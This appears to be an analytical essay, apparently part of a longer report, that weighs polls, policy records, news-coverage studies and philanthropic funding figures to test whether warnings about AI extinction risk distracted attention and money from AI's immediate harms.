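The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* in October, that the industry has set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond most people's comprehension. In his view, journalists therefore asked too little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. Ball quotes Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Like Ball's, her complaint is about whom the media trust, and someone could share it while accepting every number in the 2024 experiments.

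Ball's charge is about agenda-setting, and some of the facts fit it poorly. Coxon had left the industry and was accusing it of recklessness. He also wrote that executives tend to soften their fears when they speak to the press, which would be surprising if alarm were a sales technique. Swoboda and colleagues had noted in 2025 that companies' communications showed strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. Ball finds it odd that Coxon's posts had such an impact when Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and others had issued similar warnings for years. He suggests that the posts may have been a last straw for people already uneasy about what AI was doing to their lives. If so, worry about present effects helped the extinction story spread, and the two concerns grew together.

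The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick came closest to the original claim. He told Madison Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that he had a thousand other worries about things already bound to happen. His main example was jobs, and he wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them. Mills paraphrased him as saying that if people panic about AI killing everyone, "we won't be able to talk about anything else". He did not mention Hoes and Gilardi's study in the published interview.

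The study would not refute Mollick, because his claim is about what people discuss and what governments work on, and the experiments measured neither. A count of news stories or parliamentary questions about AI and jobs, before and after September, would be a better test, but he offers none. The interview itself is a small counterexample to his claim, because a question about extinction gave him the chance to talk about jobs, schools and health care.

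### Polls before and after September 2026

The September warnings reached far more people than any experiment could, and pollsters were already asking Americans about AI. If the distraction hypothesis held at this scale, public concern about AI's everyday harms should have dropped as the warnings spread.

The share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives barely changed between March and September 2026. It was 55% in Quinnipiac University's March poll, according to Max Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), and 53% by the end of September, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times. In the September poll, 73% were also somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

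Quinnipiac also asked respondents which concerned them more, and 52% picked humans using AI to harm humanity while 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing harm. This doesn't show that people worry more about immediate harms, because the question separates dangers by who causes them, not by when they arrive or how bad they are. People who use AI to harm humanity could be spreading deepfakes or building a biological weapon. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from mid-September, likewise found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and Americans were concerned about jobs as well.

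Worry about immediate harms was high well before Coxon resigned. Semafor reported on a May survey by Gallup and Bentley University in which nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, based on interviews in June, describes worry over job loss as rising. In Britain, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic impact in May. In December 2025, 75% of Britons had also told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. After the September warnings, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

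None of this isolates the effect of the warnings. Concern about daily life held steady at 53% in Quinnipiac's polling, but the warnings could still have distracted people if concern would otherwise have risen. In the Gallup survey, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. If that rise was under way in the spring, concern about daily life might have reached 60% by September without Coxon. The trend in other data is less steep. Pew Research Center found 38% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and the figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The jump came as ChatGPT spread and the extinction statement appeared, so the Pew data cannot separate their effects either.

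Concern about AI ending humanity has also diverged between liberals and conservatives, which a national average would hide. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Both groups lived through the same years of warnings, so something besides exposure must have made the difference, perhaps the sources they trust or the parties' positions on AI.

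Comparing one firm's spring poll with another's autumn poll doesn't solve the problem. Roser shows that wording matters a great deal. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% took it. He also leaves out opt-in panels such as YouGov's, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In his example, an opt-in poll found that 20% of young Americans called the Holocaust a myth, while Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question and got 3%.

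A survey already under way when Coxon posted would give better evidence. Researchers could compare people who answered in the days just before the post with similar people who answered the same questions about jobs, bias and extinction just after it. Slower changes in opinion would affect the result much less. The comparison would still reflect the effects of everything else in the news that week, including critics' replies telling the public to worry about jobs instead.

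## Policy agendas and funding since 2023, which the study did not test

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction had little effect on people's concern about immediate harms. But that concern keeps those harms on the political agenda only if politicians respond to it.

### Does Congress follow the public?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined this for the United States in the period before ChatGPT. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to mark which of them dealt with ethics, with innovation and the economy, or with international competition, and each could count under more than one heading.

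He then checked whether public attention and attention in Congress were high in the same weeks. Two measures that both rise over three years will look related even if neither affects the other, so he used a regression with an ARIMA model, which accounts for trends and carry-over from one week to the next. A second method, vector autoregression, models the public, Congress and the newspaper together and tests whether attention in one predicts attention in the others over the next two weeks.

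When public tweeting about AI was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets a week on AI than their usual 6.7, a rise of 22% (p = 0.003). The rise was 20% for innovation (p = 0.015) and 13% for ethics (p = 0.149), though the ethics result could easily be chance. The second method gave a similar pattern. Schiff concludes that the public has no special role in driving attention to AI's social and ethical implications.

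Only 413 of the congressional tweets concerned ethics, too few to rule out a modest influence. People who tweet about #AI are also not typical of the public, and Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of causation. His ethics category combines safety with bias and inequality, so it cannot show whether attention to safety crowds out attention to the other two. But ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of public tweets rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Since lawmakers took up the subject with so little public pressure, they could also drop it without much. The claim about policy agendas therefore needs evidence about governments themselves.

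### Britain after the extinction statement

Britain offers the critics their strongest evidence. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that the government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis, in which people presented the technology as a threat to humanity. If she is right, the warnings of 2023 altered the government's strategy within months. That would show that concern about existential risk gained influence, but the distraction claim also requires that concern about immediate harms lost influence.

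In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects tied to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The organisers had said beforehand that they did not mean to play down misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle them better.

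Time at the Bletchley summit was fixed, so discussing loss of control of AI left less time for discrimination. But the government probably would not have called a summit without that spring's alarm, and if so, the roundtable on fairness was a gain. To show a loss, critics would have to identify work on bias that officials set aside to prepare for the summit.

Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* (2024) raises a different objection. She examined the summit, the G7's Hiroshima process and OECD reports, and found that governments mostly treated generative AI as a set of risks to manage. They gave the public little say and largely neglected what the technology should be for. This is a real omission, but a summit on bias and misinformation could have made it too.

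A clearer loss came in February 2025, when British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute, announced by the government in 2023, had worked mainly on dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, but Meyer (2025) notes that it also had a partial focus on societal risks, including misinformation and bias. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that its work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told the press the focus had been on security from the start. If both men were right, the institute was doing little work on bias before the change.

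Kyle cited economic growth and the protection of citizens as reasons for the change, and told Parliament that others were already addressing bias. Although the government dropped bias, the institute's new priorities included other immediate harms, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks.

People on both sides objected. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, saw a turn towards defence and national security. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned against catastrophic risks, also warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). If talk of extinction had pushed bias off the institute's agenda, people who worry about extinction should have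 been happier with the change.

A later development fits the critics' account better. In July 2025 the institute announced the Alignment Project, which funds research on how to keep future AI systems working toward human goals. The fund exceeds £27 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a charitable grants platform. Within six months, the institute had given up work on bias and begun a large programme on a central concern of AI safety. But companies and philanthropists also paid into the fund, and there is no sign that ministers took the money from work on bias.

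### Brussels and the US Senate

AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, makes a similar charge about the European Union. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, the group's head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), notes that the European Commission's 2021 documents did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and moments later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

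This argument is more complete than the one about Bletchley because Kayser-Bril identifies something that was lost. But he relies on the order of events and does not show that fear of extinction persuaded von der Leyen to weaken any particular rule. Companies had ample reason to lobby against costly rules without that fear. The European Parliament also passed the Act in March 2024, half a year after her speech, with restrictions based on how risky each use of AI is. The warnings plainly entered European politics, but their effect on the Act remains unproven.

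*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, gives an American example of how a donor can get a sympathetic adviser close to lawmakers. In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, a large backer of AI safety, placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's forums on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. Müller and Spielkamp do not identify any issue that Heinrich neglected as a result.

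They also argue that some advocates of action on existential risk are bound to override present harms, because they multiply the chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, much like the calculation that Richards and colleagues compared to Pascal's wager. Officials who reason this way could indeed neglect present harms. But many people who fear AI do not rely on this calculation, because they think AI could kill people now alive. Legislators who accept that danger can also support measures against present harms, such as a privacy bill.

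### Biden's order and the searches of 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI is the best single piece of evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts policymakers from present harms. Issued at the end of October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the dangers of powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who wants present harms to come first, welcomed it as comprehensive. The order also fits well with Narayanan's view that the two camps had often helped each other.

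Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so these show interest more than action. We can't tell from the order what Biden would have done about discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction, but it does show that a government can address both subjects in the same document.

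In December 2023 an AI governance researcher who leans towards the AI safety camp published one of the first attempts to check the distraction claim against data. The evidence covered new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. To analyse the searches, which ran from January 2022, the researcher assumed that interest in AI affects interest in both existential risk and immediate harms, that interest in existential risk may also affect interest in immediate harms, and that all other influences on the searches are independent. Under those assumptions, any link between the two interests that remains after accounting for general interest in AI is the effect of interest in existential risk.

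The table gives five of the fourteen estimates. The effect is the change in searches for a topic when searches about existential risk rise by one standard deviation. The last column compares the months after the spring 2023 alarm with those between ChatGPT's release and the alarm. All changes are in standard deviations.

| Search topic | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Change after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
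| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

Ten of the fourteen intervals include zero. Hoes treats copyright as the one possible case of distraction, and discounts it because most searches for copyright have nothing to do with AI. But the estimate for "AI ethics" is also negative, and its interval excludes zero. Although the estimate is small and searches for the term rose substantially over the period, it is the result closest to what the critics predicted.

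The researcher admits that the causal model is inaccurate, because other influences probably affect both kinds of search, and calls the evidence weak. A Senate hearing on AI, for instance, could lead people to search for both extinction and bias on the same day, which would hide any distraction effect. Searches for Bender are also a poor measure of interest in the harms she writes about. Journalists often quoted her because she disputed the extinction warnings, which may also explain why she, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, gained Twitter followers faster around that time. The attention these critics gained may not have extended to harms such as wrongful arrests.

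### What newspapers covered

News coverage is a more direct measure of attention to the harms. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were actually about AI. They judged 31 to be mainly about short-term risks, 11 about long-term or existential risks, and 32 about no risk. Articles about both kinds of risk increased after ChatGPT's release, but those about short-term risks increased more.

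Politicians wrote none of the eleven pieces on long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of them. One of the 74 articles, from February 2023, had a headline that translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Its co-author Moa Johansson also worked on the study, so a colleague classified that article. Seventy-four articles from one country are a small sample, but they do not suggest that extinction had taken over the debate.

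A much larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It used a language model to list the harms in 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles. Legal and rights-related risks, including discrimination and privacy, appeared in 32.9%, and existential risks in only 7.24%. The existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%.

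These figures give a rough upper limit on displacement in the sample. Even if every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about an immediate harm, only about one article in fourteen would have been lost. The true number would be lower, since one article can cover several risks. But a front-page story counts the same as a brief item here, and an average over almost three years could hide a few weeks in mid-2023 when extinction dominated coverage.

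In a check of 1,060 harms, the model also put nearly 15% in a plainly wrong category. Allaham and his co-authors could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, so the sample may underrepresent the newspapers that officials read. Errors of this size are unlikely to reverse a gap between 7% and 51%.

### Money for AI safety and for immediate harms

Funding is imbalanced in the opposite direction. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August of that year alone.

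Manifund lists twelve other funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026 (the writer's own sums). Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another.

On the other side, ten American foundations announced a coalition called Humanity AI in October 2025 (eWeek, *Humanity AI Pledges $500M to Put People at Center of AI Revolution*, 2025). They promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation, one of the members. The members will give some of the money through a pooled fund and the rest directly. The fund's first grants, in May 2026, came to just over $18 million, including $10 million for a later open call (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026).

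| Funder | Main purpose | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety and security | $351m | Over $1bn expected |
| Longview Philanthropy | AI safety | $60m | $200m target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly existential risk from AI | $35m | $64m |
| OpenAI Foundation | AI safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity, young people | None | $250m (Manifund's estimate) |
| Humanity AI, whole coalition | Mostly immediate harms | Announced in October | About $100m, if spread evenly |

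So one AI safety funder expects to commit about ten times as much in 2026 as the whole coalition would in an average year. Müller and Spielkamp's complaint that long-term approaches receive outsized resources fairly describes these donors. But the ratio does not cover the two fields as a whole, because the table leaves out what universities, trade unions, civil rights groups and regulators spend on immediate harms. Some of the AI safety money also serves other purposes. For example, part of Coefficient Giving's $68 million for the research group Epoch AI will pay for work on the economics of AI.

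### Added money and displaced money

A gap of this size would exist even if AI safety had taken no money from other causes. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to AI safety. If the donor would otherwise have kept the money or spent it on vaccines, work on biased algorithms has lost nothing, and the gift adds $10 million to spending on AI. If the donor would otherwise have given $4 million of it to a group fighting biased algorithms, that work has lost $4 million. The totals are the same in both cases, so we can't tell them apart without knowing what the donor would otherwise have done.

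Coefficient Giving's record suggests that its AI safety grants did not take money from work on AI's immediate harms. Its total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025 (Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*), to over $1 billion. That is an increase of at least $330 million, of which AI safety accounts for $183 million, so the rest of its giving grew too (again the writer's own calculation). In 2026 it was also expanding its grants for global health and farm animal welfare. Judging by its other causes, much of the AI safety money would otherwise have gone to fighting malaria or improving the welfare of chickens. Those causes might have grown faster without AI safety, but that would not be a loss to work on AI's immediate harms.

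Displacement is more plausible where one budget covers both kinds of work. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition, and has also given $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of leading scientists. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records that the latest $150,000, in 2026, came from its programme on just societies, democracy and rights. A group working on discrimination might well have applied to the same programme. The sum is tiny beside Packard's part in the coalition, but researchers should examine grants like it. Müller and Spielkamp suggest that displacement could also happen within AI safety, where research on existential risk could leave less money for problems such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions.

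If displacement were severe, the critics' organisations should have struggled to raise money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $0.57 million over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ford also gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. In 2026 Humanity AI's pooled fund gave the institute another $500,000, and the same amount to AI Now, according to Causeartist. These groups are well known, and a small organisation that closed for lack of funds would not appear in a list of grants. Foundations also take months to decide, so the 2023 awards may reflect priorities from before the alarm about extinction. Still, the grants make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely.

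Better evidence would come from foundations' rejected applications, or from comparing foundations that began to fund AI safety after 2023 with similar ones that did not. If the new AI safety funders then gave less to work on immediate harms, that would suggest displacement.

Even that comparison would leave out competition for staff. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects in AI safety and biosecurity than people to do them, and it encourages the groups it supports to offer higher salaries. Some of the people those groups hire could otherwise have worked on fairness or privacy. Groups that study immediate harms could lose researchers even if their grants stayed the same or grew.
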